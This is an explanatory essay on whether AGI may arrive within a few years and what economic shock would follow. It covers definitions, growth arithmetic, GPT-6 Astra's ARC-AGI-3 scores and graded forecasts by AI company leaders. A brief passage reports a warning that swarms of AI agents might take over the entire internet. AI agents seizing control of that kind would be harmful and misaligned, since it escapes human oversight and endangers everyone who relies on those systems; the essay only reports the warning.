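# Whether AGI could arrive within a few years, and what would follow without a large economic shock

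## What is being claimed, and the economics needed to judge it

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means AI that matches people across the full range of cognitive work, though companies and researchers define it differently. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind all aim to build it, and their leaders mostly expect to do so within a few years. Forecasts of the economic effects range from an economy that doubles every few years to one whose growth barely changes. In public debate, people often conflate the question of when AGI will arrive with the question of how much it will change.

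Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, addressed both questions in an interview at the New York Times DealBook Summit in December 2024. He guessed that AGI would come "sooner than most people in the world think" and that it would "matter much less", according to Heath's *Sam Altman lowers the bar for AGI* in The Verge. But he also said that things would "grow faster" after AGI, and that a long stretch of development would still separate AGI from "superintelligence", the industry's word for systems well beyond human ability. He attributed the small early effect to inertia in society and said that perhaps not much would change in the first couple of years, "and then maybe a lot changes". He was therefore predicting a delayed effect at least as much as a small one.

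Altman returned to the theme in October 2025, when he said on the podcast of the venture capital firm a16z that AGI would "go whooshing by" (*Sam Altman on Sora, Energy, and Building an AI Empire*). He compared it to the Turing test, which counts a machine as intelligent if people who converse with it cannot tell it from a human. In his account, passing the test had seemed impossibly far off, but when computers passed, people were alarmed for a week or two and then carried on. Ben Horowitz, the firm's co-founder, suggested that AGI would not be "the singularity" (a point at which machines improve so fast that nobody can foresee what follows), and Altman agreed. Two months later, on the Big Technology Podcast, he spoke of it in the past tense, saying that AGI "kinda went whooshing by" and did not change the world much, "or it will in the long term". Windows Central's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman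 claims 'AGI' might have already "whooshed by"* quotes the passage.

Altman's reasons support different conclusions. He told a16z that people and societies adapt more readily than anyone expects, and that change had turned out more continuous than he once thought. Adaptability concerns how a change feels to the people living through it. People in China got used to growth of around 10% a year, but it still transformed the country. Inertia, the reason he gave in 2024, affects the speed of a change but does not limit its eventual size. In the a16z interview, Altman also predicted that within two years models would be making important scientific discoveries, with a significant impact on the world.

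His later remarks conflict with each other. In July, Fortune (2026) quoted him as saying "We are now, like, in the singularity", which is hard to reconcile with what he had told Horowitz. In August, according to The Next Web's *Sam Altman says AI still has not had its iPhone moment*, he said that he had expected disruption soon after the release of GPT-4 in 2023. He said it had not come because the economy has "so much inertia", and that "we've all been too ambitious on timelines". He gave no figures for growth, employment or wages in any of these remarks, so no later statistic could show him to be wrong. The position he sketched is still worth examining because more careful people hold versions of it.

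### A date and a size of effect

Forecasters can expect AGI soon or late, and in either case can expect a large or a small economic shock. In 2024 and 2025, Altman expected AGI soon and a small shock. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, also expects such systems within a few years, but with a large shock. Fortune (2025) reported his warning that AI could eliminate half of all entry-level white-collar jobs.

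Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu, researchers who co-founded the start-up Mechanize, said in 2025 that AGI was probably decades away. They have also argued that economic growth could far exceed anything on record once machines can do most human work, so their view combines a late arrival with a large effect. The economist Daron Acemoglu comes closest to expecting a late arrival and a small effect. He doubts that AGI is near, and in 2024 he estimated that AI would add less than 1% in total to US productivity over ten years. But that estimate is for AI that falls short of AGI, so it doesn't cover the effects of AGI itself.

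Most of the evidence bears on only one of the two claims. Test scores and trends in computing power help estimate when AGI might arrive, but they are little use for predicting how quickly a hospital or a law firm will reorganise its work. Studies of past technologies help predict the speed of that reorganisation but provide little evidence about when AGI might arrive.

The definition of AGI does link the claims, however. With a lower bar, AGI arrives earlier and matters less, even if nobody's expectations of the technology change. Heath suspected something of this kind in 2024. OpenAI's leaders seemed to be using "superintelligence" for what they used to call AGI, and announcing AGI would at the time have given the company a way out of its profit-sharing agreement with Microsoft. Part of the apparent gap between Altman and Amodei may therefore come from their using the term differently.

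### Output, productivity and the labour share

Gross domestic product (GDP) is the market value of everything an economy produces for final use in a year. It includes a loaf that a household buys but not the flour the baker bought to make it, since the price of the loaf already covers the flour. Economists remove the effect of inflation to get real GDP, and divide that by population to get output per person, the usual rough measure of average living standards.

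Output can grow because there is more labour, because there is more capital (machines, buildings, computers), or because the economy gets more out of the same labour and capital. The third source is total factor productivity, or TFP. The standard way to separate them starts from a simple equation:

Y = A × K^α × L^(1−α)

Y is output, K capital, L hours of labour and A is TFP. The exponent α is the weight of capital, which under standard assumptions equals the share of income that goes to the owners of capital. In terms of growth rates the equation becomes:

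growth of Y = growth of A + α × growth of K + (1−α) × growth of L

If α is 0.4 and output grows by 3% in a year, capital by 3% and hours by 1%, then capital accounts for 1.2 points of the growth and labour for 0.6. The remaining 1.2 points are TFP. Nobody observes TFP directly. It is the growth that capital and labour don't explain, so it includes better technology, better management and measurement errors.

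AI can enter this equation in more than one place. Data centres are capital, and building them raises GDP even before they make any office more productive. A tool that lets an accountant finish in half the time raises A. A system that could do the accountant's whole job would behave more like extra labour, and much of the disagreement about growth after AGI is about that possibility.

The labour share is the fraction of national income that goes to workers as pay and benefits; in the United States it has been roughly 60%. Owners of capital receive most of the rest, as profits, rent and interest. GDP does not measure this split.

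### A one-time rise and a faster rate

People who disagree about AI and growth often have different kinds of change in mind. A level effect is a one-time rise in output, while a growth effect is a lasting rise in output's annual growth rate.

Suppose AI produces a one-time gain that leaves output 20% higher than it would otherwise have been, and the gain arrives evenly over ten years. This adds about 1.8 percentage points to yearly growth (1.2^(1/10) − 1 ≈ 0.018). After ten years, growth returns to its old rate, but output stays 20% above its old path. If growth instead stays at 10% a year, output doubles about every seven years (ln 2 ÷ ln 1.1 ≈ 7.3), compared with every 35 years at 2% growth.

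| Output, starting from 100 | After 10 years | After 20 years | After 30 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% a year throughout | 122 | 149 | 181 |
| 2% a year, plus a one-time 20% over the first decade | 146 | 178 | 217 |
| 10% a year throughout | 259 | 673 | 1,745 |

The one-time gain would raise growth to nearly 4%, close to double its old rate, for the first ten years. In the fifth year, an observer could not tell from GDP alone whether the faster growth would last.

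How long a level effect takes to arrive matters as much as its size. In an illustrative calculation in the Summer 2026 *Journal of Economic Perspectives*, the economist Charles Jones finds that GDP rises by 19% if AI replaces all cognitive labour, which he takes to be half of the economy's inputs. Conversable Economist (2026), a blog by the journal's managing editor, summarises the article and adds that changes of this size would take a few decades. Spread over thirty years, a 19% rise would add about 0.6 points a year to growth, which would be welcome but hard to detect amid recessions and recoveries. Over five years it would add about 3.5 points a year, which would be a large increase.

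### Three yardsticks for a large shock

An economic shock counts as large here if, within about a decade, it moves output, employment or wages outside the range that earlier technologies produced. Such a shock could show up in growth, employment or the division of income.

US income per person has grown unusually steadily since 1870, averaging about 2% a year through the Great Depression and the rebound that followed. Over 150 years, that compounds to roughly a twentyfold rise. According to Jones, quoted in Conversable Economist, apparently none of the major technologies of the period changed the long-run rate, including electrification, the internal combustion engine, antibiotics, the transistor and the internet. A desktop computer is now about 100 million times as powerful as the best machines of the early 1970s, yet growth continued much as before. A decade of 4% annual growth per person,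 in peacetime and without a slump to recover from, would be well outside this record.

It is less clear what the record implies for AGI. The blog suggests that all these inventions may have been needed just to keep growth at 2%, in which case AI could be the next in the series and growth would stay at that rate. But every technology on the list took over some tasks and left the rest to people, and a system that matched people at all cognitive work would not leave them as much to do. The 2% record is therefore strong evidence about technologies like electricity, but weaker evidence about AGI.

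The share of American workers in farming fell from about half in 1870 to less than 2% today without mass unemployment, because the change took generations. A large employment shock would be a fall in the share of adults with jobs that happened within a few years and outlasted an ordinary recession. Altman does not expect one. In October 2026 he said that there would be no "job apocalypse", but warned of substantial disruption in the short term, according to Mint's *Sam Altman's 'chronic disappointment' with MBA students*. Amodei gives a graver warning, about the loss of half of entry-level white-collar jobs. That would be a disaster for new graduates but would leave most workers where they were, so it matters whether a forecast refers to total employment or only part of it.

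The division of income can shift even while everyone keeps a job. If national income rises by 20%, from 100 to 120, while the labour share falls from 60% to 45%, workers' total income falls by 10%, from 60 to 54. Altman is far from reassuring about this. He said in March 2026 that capitalism has depended on something like a balance of power between labour and capital, and that if it becomes hard "to outwork a GPU" (the type of chip that runs AI models), "then that changes". Fortune (2026) reported that he had no remedy and thought nobody else had one.

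A forecast can therefore pass one of these tests and fail another, so a claim of "no large shock" is incomplete without a measure. In the example above, growth and the division of income both change sharply, while employment need not change. Conversely, AI could displace several million office workers who then find worse-paid work elsewhere, with little effect on total output.

### How to read a forecast

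Forecasts of AGI come in several forms, and headlines tend to reduce them all to a single year.

A forecaster whose median date for AGI is 2035 thinks it as likely as not that AGI will have arrived by the end of that year. The same forecaster might think 2030 is the most likely single year, because the remaining probability is spread over many later decades and includes some chance that AGI never arrives. When a survey reports the median of a panel, half of its members gave that date or a later one, and the spread of their answers may be more informative than the median.

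A probability by a date gives one point on the same curve. "25% by 2028" implies a median later than 2028, so it is not a prediction that AGI will come in 2028. If the year passes without AGI, that does not refute the forecaster, who gave that outcome a 75% chance. It would count heavily against a forecaster who said 95%. Judging the more cautious forecaster requires checking many of their forecasts to see whether the things they call 25% likely happen about a quarter of the time.

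A date range means little without a probability. An 80% range of 2028 to 2050 usually leaves a 10% chance of an earlier date and a 10% chance of a later one (or never). Company leaders often give a range such as "two to five years" without a probability, so a listener cannot tell whether five years is a pessimistic case or a firm limit. Altman's "sooner than most people in the world think" is even vaguer, since it includes neither a date nor an estimate of what most people think.

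Forecasts of AGI's economic effects are usually conditional on AGI arriving. To get the chance that AGI arrives and a large shock follows, one multiplies the chance of arrival by the chance of a shock given arrival. A person who gives AGI a 50% chance of arriving by 2030, and a large shock a 20% chance in the decade after such an arrival, gives the two together a 10% chance. That person can agree with Amodei about the date and still think the sequence he fears is unlikely.

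## What people mean by AGI

A forecast of AGI by 2030 could refer to a system that passes a hard exam or to one that could replace every worker in the economy.

### Definitions in use

The best-known definition comes from OpenAI's charter, which describes AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". This definition compares AI with people at work, so whether a system qualifies depends on which jobs an economy pays for. The charter doesn't specify whether "most" is measured by tasks, hours or wages, or whether manual work counts, though building, nursing and cooking make up a good part of any economy. OpenAI's *Our vision for the future of AGI* defines the term more loosely, as AI systems "generally smarter than humans", and doesn't mention work in the definition.

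Amodei, in *The Adolescence of Technology*, prefers the term "powerful AI". He means a model that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner across most relevant fields and has all the tools of a remote worker. It can take on tasks that last hours, days or weeks and finish them alone, asking for clarification where a good employee would. It has no body, but it can operate robots and laboratory equipment through a computer. The hardware that trained the model could run millions of copies, each at roughly 10 to 100 times human speed. Amodei summarizes this as a "country of geniuses in a datacenter". Much of the definition's economic significance comes from the number and speed of the copies, because a single system of Nobel standard could not do the work of a whole workforce.

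Demis Hassabis, the chief executive of Google DeepMind, defines AGI as a system with the full range of human cognitive abilities. He gave this definition at a summit in New Delhi in February 2026, according to The Asia Business Daily's *DeepMind CEO*. NDTV's *AI Can Win Math Gold But Miss Easy Sums* lists three ways in which he said current systems fall short: they stop learning once training ends, they cannot form plans that span years, and they can win a gold medal in a mathematics olympiad yet get an easy problem wrong when its wording is unfamiliar.

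Hassabis has also proposed an "Einstein test". Developers would train a model only on knowledge available up to 1911 and see whether it could derive general relativity, which Einstein completed in 1915. By 1911 Einstein had already published special relativity and the idea that gravity and acceleration have equivalent effects, so the model would start with some of the ideas it needed. Even so, passing the test would require far more than most people can do. Developers would also have to train a new model from scratch, because any model trained on modern physics would already have general relativity in its training data. If the new model failed, the cause might be the small amount of text that survives from before 1911.

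Shane Legg, who co-founded DeepMind with Hassabis, uses a scale on which minimal AGI can handle the cognitive tasks that most people typically do, and full AGI can also match exceptional achievements such as new scientific theories and symphonies. Hassabis's AGI is close to Legg's full AGI, which Legg expects three to six years after minimal AGI, according to The Decoder's *Deepmind co-founder Shane Legg sees 50 percent chance of "minimal AGI" by 2028*. Legg and Hassabis could therefore agree about the technology and still give dates for "AGI" several years apart.

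To count as AGI under Legg's test, a system must first pass a broad set of typical human cognitive tasks. Teams of people with full access to it must then search for months without finding a weak point. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind report that Legg co-wrote, uses a slightly easier standard of roughly median human performance on most cognitive tasks. According to the report, the first system to meet this standard will probably be superhuman at many of those tasks, because current models already are.

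The most demanding definition comes from Tom Cunningham, an economist who used to work at OpenAI. In *Taking AGI Literally*, he uses "AGI" to mean a system that can do every task that any human can do, including tasks that require rare skills and, through a robot, physical tasks.

| Definition | Physical work | Reliability | Learning on the job | Low cost | Actual deployment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
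| OpenAI's charter: better than people at most valuable work | Unclear | Implied | Not stated | Not stated | Depends on the reading |
| Amodei's powerful AI | Only through machines it controls | Implied | Not stated | Partly: millions of copies | No |
| Hassabis's full range of human cognition | No | Yes | Yes | Not stated | No |
| Legg's minimal AGI | No | Yes: months of searching find no weak point | Implied, since most people do it | Not stated | No |
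| Cunningham's every human task | Yes, through robots | Implied | Implied | Not stated | No |

None of the five definitions limits how much a system can cost. A system that did all of an accountant's work for $500 an hour could satisfy Legg's definition and still displace hardly any accountants. It is less clear whether the charter's definition requires deployment, because "outperform" could mean that the systems would do better than people if employers used them, or that they already do better in real jobs.

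### GPT-6 Astra against the definitions

Whether OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, counts as AGI depends heavily on the definition used. Much of the argument about it concerned ARC-AGI-3, a set of simple turn-based games that come without instructions. Players have to explore, work out the goal and the rules, and then plan how to win. People can solve all of the games. ARC Prize, the organisation behind the benchmark, tested about 500 members of the public. It compares the number of moves an AI system makes on each level with the number made by the median person who finished it.

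ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives two scores, 62.7% and 99.9%, from two test harnesses. A harness is the software that connects a model to a test and controls what the model can carry over between turns. With the Standard harness, which is the same for every company's models, Astra kept only the notes it wrote. With the Provider Adapter harness, it also kept its hidden reasoning between turns and condensed long sessions so it could reuse earlier work.

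Many reports compare the 99.9% with the 7.8% scored by GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI's earlier model. The two scores came from different harnesses, as *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* pointed out in correcting TNW's earlier coverage. On the Standard harness, which Sol used, the newer model scored 62.7%, which is still a very large jump.

OpenAI had objected to the Standard harness before Astra came out. *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (OpenAI, 2026) describes a game in which no leading model had got past the first level under the official conditions. Sol solved all six levels once it could retain its reasoning. The objection is reasonable, because a person who plays these games remembers why they made the last move. Part of Astra's lower score may therefore reflect lost memory rather than a failure to understand the game. Customers also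 buy the model together with its memory software. ARC Prize replies that a shared, minimal interface makes models comparable, and that a future AGI should be able to win under those conditions.

Strands Agents, which makes harnesses (the software around a model), claims that its harness raised the score of another company's model, Claude Opus 5, from 30.16% to 99.95%. If a harness can make this much difference, the score measures the model and the harness together, so anyone who defines AGI as a property of "a system" has to specify what the system includes.

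ARC Prize declined to call Astra AGI on either score. It defines AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. Astra did well on efficiency, needing fewer moves than the median person on 96% of levels when it used the Provider Adapter. But these games have fixed rules and definite goals, and they leave out many of the skills a human can acquire. ARC Prize had also said when it launched the benchmark that a top score would not prove a system was AGI.

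Astra clearly does not meet Cunningham's definition, since it cannot do every task at a computer, let alone every physical one. OpenAI's launch post, *GPT-6 Astra*, reports scores of 41.4% on AutomationBench, a test of professional work, and 59.3% on Agents' Last Exam, a test of computer use. The post gives no human scores for comparison, so these results cannot show whether Astra outperforms people, and they give little support to a claim that it does so at most valuable work. Whether Astra meets the charter's definition is undecided at best.

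In mathematics, Astra meets part of Amodei's definition of powerful AI. OpenAI says Astra helped prove that infinitely many pairs of prime numbers lie at most 186 apart, down from the previous best bound of 240. But Astra has not met the whole definition, which also requires ability across many fields and the endurance to work unsupervised for weeks. It scored only 37.1% on GeneBench Pro, a science benchmark, and the launch results do not demonstrate that endurance.

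Hassabis evidently does not think that Astra meets his definition of AGI. In October 2026 he still placed AGI two to three years away, according to The Free Press Journal (2026). Astra can keep notes during a long job and search its earlier work, but this is closer to looking something up than to learning a skill. The Einstein test cannot show whether Astra qualifies, because Astra's training data already covers relativity.

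Legg's minimal AGI is harder to rule out. Astra is too new for anyone to have spent months looking for its weak points, so whether it passes his test is still unknown. Genewein and colleagues describe current models as superhuman in many respects but "not yet general enough". Astra clearly qualifies as AGI only if a near-perfect benchmark score is enough, and the benchmark's creators reject that standard.

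### Definitions that settle the economics in advance

Cunningham treats AGI as a perfect substitute for labour, which means that an employer could swap a person for a machine in any task without loss. If H is the number of human workers and M the number of machines, each able to do one person's work, the economy's total labour is simply:

L = H + M

L can then grow as fast as companies can build and power more machines. No task stays scarce merely because only people can do it. Cunningham argues that if a few essential tasks still need people and hold back everything else, AGI has not arrived.

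Cunningham's answer follows from the definition, but it shifts the disagreement to when AGI will arrive. Under this definition, an economist who expects human bottlenecks to last for decades is predicting late AGI, even if Cunningham expects the same machines. He suspects something like this is going on, and admits he doesn't know how much of the dispute is about definitions. The definition rules out only human bottlenecks. Land, energy and minerals would remain scarce, as he accepts, and governments could still forbid some uses.

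A definition based on a test score has the opposite defect, because no economic conclusion follows from it. An insurer that wants to automate its claims department needs to know how often the system makes expensive mistakes, what it costs to run and who is liable when it goes wrong, and it can't learn any of this from a score of 99.9% on a set of puzzle games.

Legg's definition of minimal AGI specifies a substantial ability but not its economic effect, which depends on price, on the tasks left to people and on how fast organisations adapt. Amodei's "powerful AI" implies a larger effect, since he specifies millions of fast copies. But those copies have no bodies, and he notes that the response time of the physical world may limit them.

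Altman's remark that AGI went "whooshing by" could be true of a system that passed a celebrated test, but not of Cunningham's AGI, since nobody would overlook machines able to do every job. The claim that AGI will come soon and change little is informative only if the definition requires a high level of ability but doesn't specify the economic effects.

### Whether AGI is a milestone

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, think that looking for a threshold is a mistake. They argued this in 2025 in *AGI is not a milestone*, published in their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology, after some commentators had called OpenAI's o3 model a kind of AGI. The atomic bomb was a sensible milestone for the Manhattan Project, they argue, because nobody could doubt that a bomb had exploded and its use had immediate consequences. They think neither will be true of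 AGI.

They argue that nobody will be able to observe AGI's arrival because every type of definition fails. OpenAI's charter defines AGI by its impact, and they call any attempt to test for that in a laboratory "a category error", since impact depends on the world as much as on the system. In their example, society will not let AI systems run large experiments on people, so no system can do the whole of a medical researcher's job, however able it is. Other definitions concern a system's inner workings, such as whether it truly understands causes, but researchers cannot reliably observe this. Benchmark performance is easy to observe, but developers can optimise for it without producing anything useful.

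IEEE Spectrum's *Will We Know Artificial General Intelligence When We See It?* adds "vibes" to the ways people define AGI. Narayanan and Kapoor take the reaction to o3 as evidence that this approach fails too, since some people saw the model as AGI and others saw it as a marginal improvement.

AI as Normal Technology also separates a system's capabilities, such as proving theorems, from the power people choose to grant it, such as permission to order materials or direct experiments. It criticises Amodei's definition for conflating the two. It concludes that, because useful adoption takes decades, a company's announcement of AGI should not change anybody's plans.

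Narayanan and Kapoor's argument about the charter is weaker than it looks. A system might be able to do a job that the law reserves for people, just as a surgeon without a licence can still know how to operate. Employers can test this with trials in real workplaces, one occupation at a time. Narayanan and Kapoor answer that no trial reproduces all the complications of the real world, so certainty will come only after wide adoption. They are probably right, but trials could remove much of the uncertainty well before then.

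A vague threshold can also mark a real change. Nobody can name the day a child became an adult or the year Britain became an industrial country, but both changes were large. Genewein and colleagues similarly treat machine intelligence as a continuum, and see no need for an exact boundary between AGI and superintelligence as long as the two are far apart. They also define "human level" by what people can do today, because better tools and education would otherwise keep raising the standard.

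This reply defends the concept of AGI but does not show that its arrival would be sudden. Genewein and colleagues themselves doubt there will be a single transforming step and think a series of large changes may be more likely, which is close to Narayanan and Kapoor's view.

The strongest candidate for a sharp threshold is the point at which a system designs and builds language models as well as its human makers do. A reader proposed this in a comment on the essay in the newsletter, then called AI Snake Oil. Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that crossing this threshold would lead to unlimited acceleration, but they concede that they could be wrong, that some effects might then be abrupt, and that early-warning systems are worth having. They add that definitions of AGI do not capture this ability. A company could reach the threshold with a system too narrow to count as AGI, or announce AGI while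 still far from the threshold.

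## Who expects AGI soon, and how their forecasts have fared

In August 2026, Altman told TIME that OpenAI would have a system he would call AGI before the end of the year. Mark Chen, the company's head of research, said it was about 80% of the way there. Both were interviewed for Heath's *Inside OpenAI’s Reboot* (2026). Infobae's *Qué es la inteligencia artificial general* (2026), a Spanish-language account of the interviews, points out that there is no scale for measuring Chen's 80%. Most other company leaders who name a date expect AGI between 2027 and 2029.

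### The leaders' dates

A year earlier, in September 2025, Altman had sounded less hurried, telling the German newspaper Die Welt that he would be "very surprised" if, by 2030, no model could do things that people cannot. Quiroz-Gutierrez reported this for Fortune at the time in *Sam Altman thinks AI will surpass human intelligence by 2030*. Fortune republished the article in June 2026, so the forecast can easily be mistaken for a recent one. On 1 December 2026 Altman told a conference that OpenAI's next models would be the smartest thing known in the universe, but his remarks as reported in Business Standard's *AI progress 'astonishing', driving 'new renaissance'* (2026) included no date for AGI.

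Amodei's dates have moved less. In his October 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, he wrote that powerful AI could come as early as 2026 but might take much longer. He was firmer at the World Economic Forum in Davos in January 2025, where he said AI would be "broadly better than almost all humans at almost all things" by 2026 or 2027, as quoted in Gizmodo's *Big Tech Says Superintelligent AI Is in Sight. The Average Expert Disagrees*. The Free Press Journal gives the same forecast as two to three years, which would run to January 2028. A year after Davos, he wrote in *The Adolescence of Technology* that powerful AI might be one to two years away but could be considerably further off.

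Hassabis's forecast has changed the most. In December 2025 he told the news site Axios that AGI could be five to ten years away, according to Tom's Guide's *Google's AI chief says human-level AI could arrive by 2028* (2026), and he repeated this in Davos in January. Around the start of June he told an audience at Stanford that it would come in about 2030, "plus or minus a year". Marcus compared the two statements in *Sir Demis Hassabis vs Sir Demis Hassabis* (2026). By October Hassabis was saying two to three years, or late 2028 to late 2029.

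Outlets disagree about his earlier figures, partly because the Wall Street Journal gave his previous estimate as three to five years. Counted from spring 2026, that means about 2029 to 2031, which matches what he said at Stanford. Most of the disagreement disappears when each figure is dated by month. Even so, in nine months the late end of his range has moved about seven years earlier. A less demanding definition of AGI may explain part of this change. In Davos he also required physical skill, where he thought robots were far behind, while the definition reported in October covers only cognitive abilities.

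Legg's forecast has barely changed. In September 2026 he was still "comfortable" with a 50% chance of minimal AGI by 2028, according to CNA's *DeepMind co-founder warns AI capabilities must not outrun safety controls, FT reports*. He also said it was premature to declare that AGI had arrived, which executives at Nvidia and OpenAI had recently done.

Elon Musk, who owns a competing AI company, has pushed his date back. In April 2024 he guessed that AI would be smarter than any one human by around the end of 2025. In August 2026 he wrote that it would do anything digital at a superhuman level by the end of 2027. *Elon Musk is on a prediction rampage* (Marcus, 2026) quotes both forecasts, and *Elon Musk's Bold Timeline* (NDTV Profit, 2026) also reports the second.

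Musk also made a larger claim in July 2026, telling The Economist that AI would exceed the intelligence of all humanity within about five years, according to Népszava's *Elon Musk* (2026). Ingham's headline, *Musk says AI will surpass human intelligence within five years* (2026), refers only to "human intelligence", a much lower bar. Musk had also given five years for AI to overtake all humans together in April 2024, so his forecast date slipped by about 27 months.

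Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive of Meta, wrote in July 2025 that superintelligence was "in sight", without saying when it would arrive. In the spring of 2026, Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, told Kantrowitz in *OpenAI President Greg Brockman* that text models were "going to go to AGI", also without giving a date.

| Who and when | Forecast | What would count as right | Status in December 2026 |
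|---|---|---|---|
| Musk, April 2024 | AI "smarter than any one human", probably around the end of 2025 | A system better than every person at every kind of thinking | Missed |
| Amodei, October 2024 | Powerful AI possibly as early as 2026 | Almost any date, since he said only that it could happen | Ungradable |
| Amodei, January 2025 | AI better than almost all people at almost everything by 2026 or 2027 | Trials against people across most kinds of work | Open |
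| Amodei, March 2025 | AI writing 90% of code within three to six months | A count of new code across the industry | Missed |
| Zuckerberg, July 2025 | Superintelligence "in sight" | No date given | Ungradable |
| Altman, September 2025 | By 2030, models that do things people cannot | Unclear, since narrow programs already do | Ungradable |
| Hassabis, January 2026 | AGI in five to ten years | Every human cognitive ability, plus physical skill | Open, but he has replaced it |
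| Musk, July 2026 | AI exceeding all humanity in about five years | No agreed measure exists | Ungradable |
| Altman, August 2026 | An internal system he would call AGI by the end of 2026 | Altman's own judgement | Due this month, but outsiders cannot check it |
| Musk, August 2026 | Superhuman at anything digital by the end of 2027 | No computer task left at which people do better | Open |
| Legg, September 2026 | 50% chance of minimal AGI by 2028 | His tests, but one outcome cannot refute a 50% forecast | Open |
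| Hassabis, October 2026 | AGI in two to three years | The full range of human cognitive abilities | Open |

### Forecasts that have come due

Musk's forecast for 2025 was wrong. About three weeks after the deadline, Hassabis, who has no commercial reason to play down AI, said in Davos that current systems were "nowhere near" the highest levels of human creativity.

Amodei's forecast about code was also wrong, though less badly. In March 2025 he said that AI would be writing 90% of code within three to six months, which meant September at the latest. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026), a website that grades well-known predictions with help from AI models, counts this as a miss. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) says that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company merged that May. So eight months after the deadline, even a company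 that builds these tools was apparently short of 90%. But Claude's share had been in the low single digits before February 2025, so Amodei was right that it would rise very fast.

The Ledger also marks Altman down for saying that AI agents would join the workforce in 2025. This verdict is harsher, because he had written only that it "may" happen. By September 2026 the site had settled five of its eleven forecasts and judged one correct. In that one, Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, predicted that an AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. The site chooses the loudest predictions, which are probably not the most careful. Its yes-or-no verdicts also treat a forecast that comes true six months late the same as one that never does.

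Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, estimates that the leaders' forecasts were only slightly too optimistic over the previous 18 months, and that what they expected within six months tended to take six to 18. Todd is not a neutral judge, since he argued in March 2025 that AGI by 2030 was a serious possibility, but he publishes his own misses alongside everyone else's.

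It is unclear how his rule of thumb applies to longer forecasts. If events usually come up to a year later than the leaders forecast, however far ahead the forecast is, Hassabis's range of two to three years would end in 2030 at the latest. If events take up to three times as long as forecast, it could stretch to 2035. No leader's forecast of AGI made three or more years ahead has come due in this record, so there is no way yet to tell which version is right.

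Altman's deadline comes first, but it will be hard to tell whether his forecast was right, because the system may stay inside OpenAI and he alone decides whether it qualifies. In January 2025 he called AGI "a very sloppy term" and said some people would apply it to any of the five levels OpenAI uses to track its progress, according to PYMNTS's *Sam Altman*. Musk's forecast for 2027 is much easier to check, because a single digital task that people still do better would refute it. Marcus says he has twice offered Musk a million-dollar bet on such forecasts and has had no reply.

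### The leaders as witnesses

Company leaders see models months before anyone else does. In an interview with Axios (2026) on 2 September 2026, Altman asked people to "take our word for it" that far more capable models were coming soon. This proved accurate the next day, when OpenAI began to release GPT-6 Astra, which made a very large jump on ARC-AGI-3.

This advantage shrinks for longer-range forecasts. A leader who has used next spring's model knows a good deal about next year. But leaders know hardly more than informed outsiders about whether systems in 2029 will learn on the job or run a project for months, because both must rely on trends and judgement.

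They also have a commercial interest in AI. Anthropic's shares began trading on 19 November 2026 and rose 17% above the offer price, according to The Business Times' *The end might be nigh. Here, have some Anthropic shares* (2026). SpaceX, which owns Musk's AI business, had gone public in June. A commenter on *The case for AGI by 2030*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, says that heads of AI companies have overwhelming reasons to give the shortest dates they can, and compares relying on their forecasts to relying on tobacco executives to judge the safety of tobacco. Hassabis has admitted to a different motive, saying that he meant some of his urgent language to make governments, economists and the public take the technology more seriously.

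Laboratory leaders' incentives to sound optimistic are a good reason to discount their dates, but don't explain why those dates change over time or differ between leaders. Hassabis had much the same incentives in January 2026 as in October, yet his estimate changed by years. A year ago, his date and Amodei's were several years apart, although both run leading laboratories.

Several leaders have also asked for slower progress, even though they have a commercial interest in selling AI. In September Amodei called on the industry to slow down. He wrote that AI had been advancing "drastically faster" since the summer, and that within six to twelve months a swarm of AI agents might be able to take over the entire internet (Ma, 2026, *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei and AI whistleblower Jacob Coxon agree*). Altman agreed that development should slow, and said that safety, not business pressure, must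 set the pace (Fortune, 2026, *Sam Altman on the burden of leading OpenAI amid AI safety concerns*).

A warning can still be good advertising, since a product that might take over the internet is evidently powerful. A shared limit on the pace of AI development would also protect the companies already ahead. A company gives stronger evidence of sincerity when it makes a sacrifice, as OpenAI says it did in September by pausing training and evaluation of its most capable models. The Free Press Journal's *ChatGPT Turns 4* (2026) describes the essay in which OpenAI reports the pause and asks for shared limits on superintelligence. The pause makes it more likely that OpenAI's leaders believe their own warnings. It is weaker evidence about when AGI will arrive, because a system can be dangerous long before it can do most of what people do.

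Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher who now runs an investment fund, told investors in a letter dated 28 November 2026 that he expected AGI around 2027 or 2028, Mint reported. His motives are similarly mixed, since his fund will lose money if he is badly wrong, but he also needs clients who find the forecast exciting.

### Forecasters outside the companies

The latest dates come from the Forecasting Research Institute, which regularly surveys a panel of AI experts and "superforecasters", people with an outstanding record of predicting world events. In *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026), the median expert puts AGI in 2050 and the median superforecaster in 2047. Both dates assume that AGI arrives before 2100, which the median expert considers 80% likely. That implies roughly a 40% chance of AGI by 2050 (half of 80%), so the experts' date would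 be later without that assumption.

However, the institute counts a system as AGI only if it outperforms a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation, so falling short in just one would delay AGI's arrival.

On Metaculus, a website where anyone can enter forecasts, the expected date of AGI depends heavily on the definition. In July 2026 its users expected "weakly general AI" in August 2028 and the "first general AI system" in October 2032. The second date is four years later because its definition is stricter and requires, among other things, a robot able to assemble a model car. Earlier studies reviewed by Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation, found that Metaculus users did better than chance on AI questions but worse than on the site's other subjects. Open Philanthropy's own analysis found that they had underestimated progress on benchmarks.

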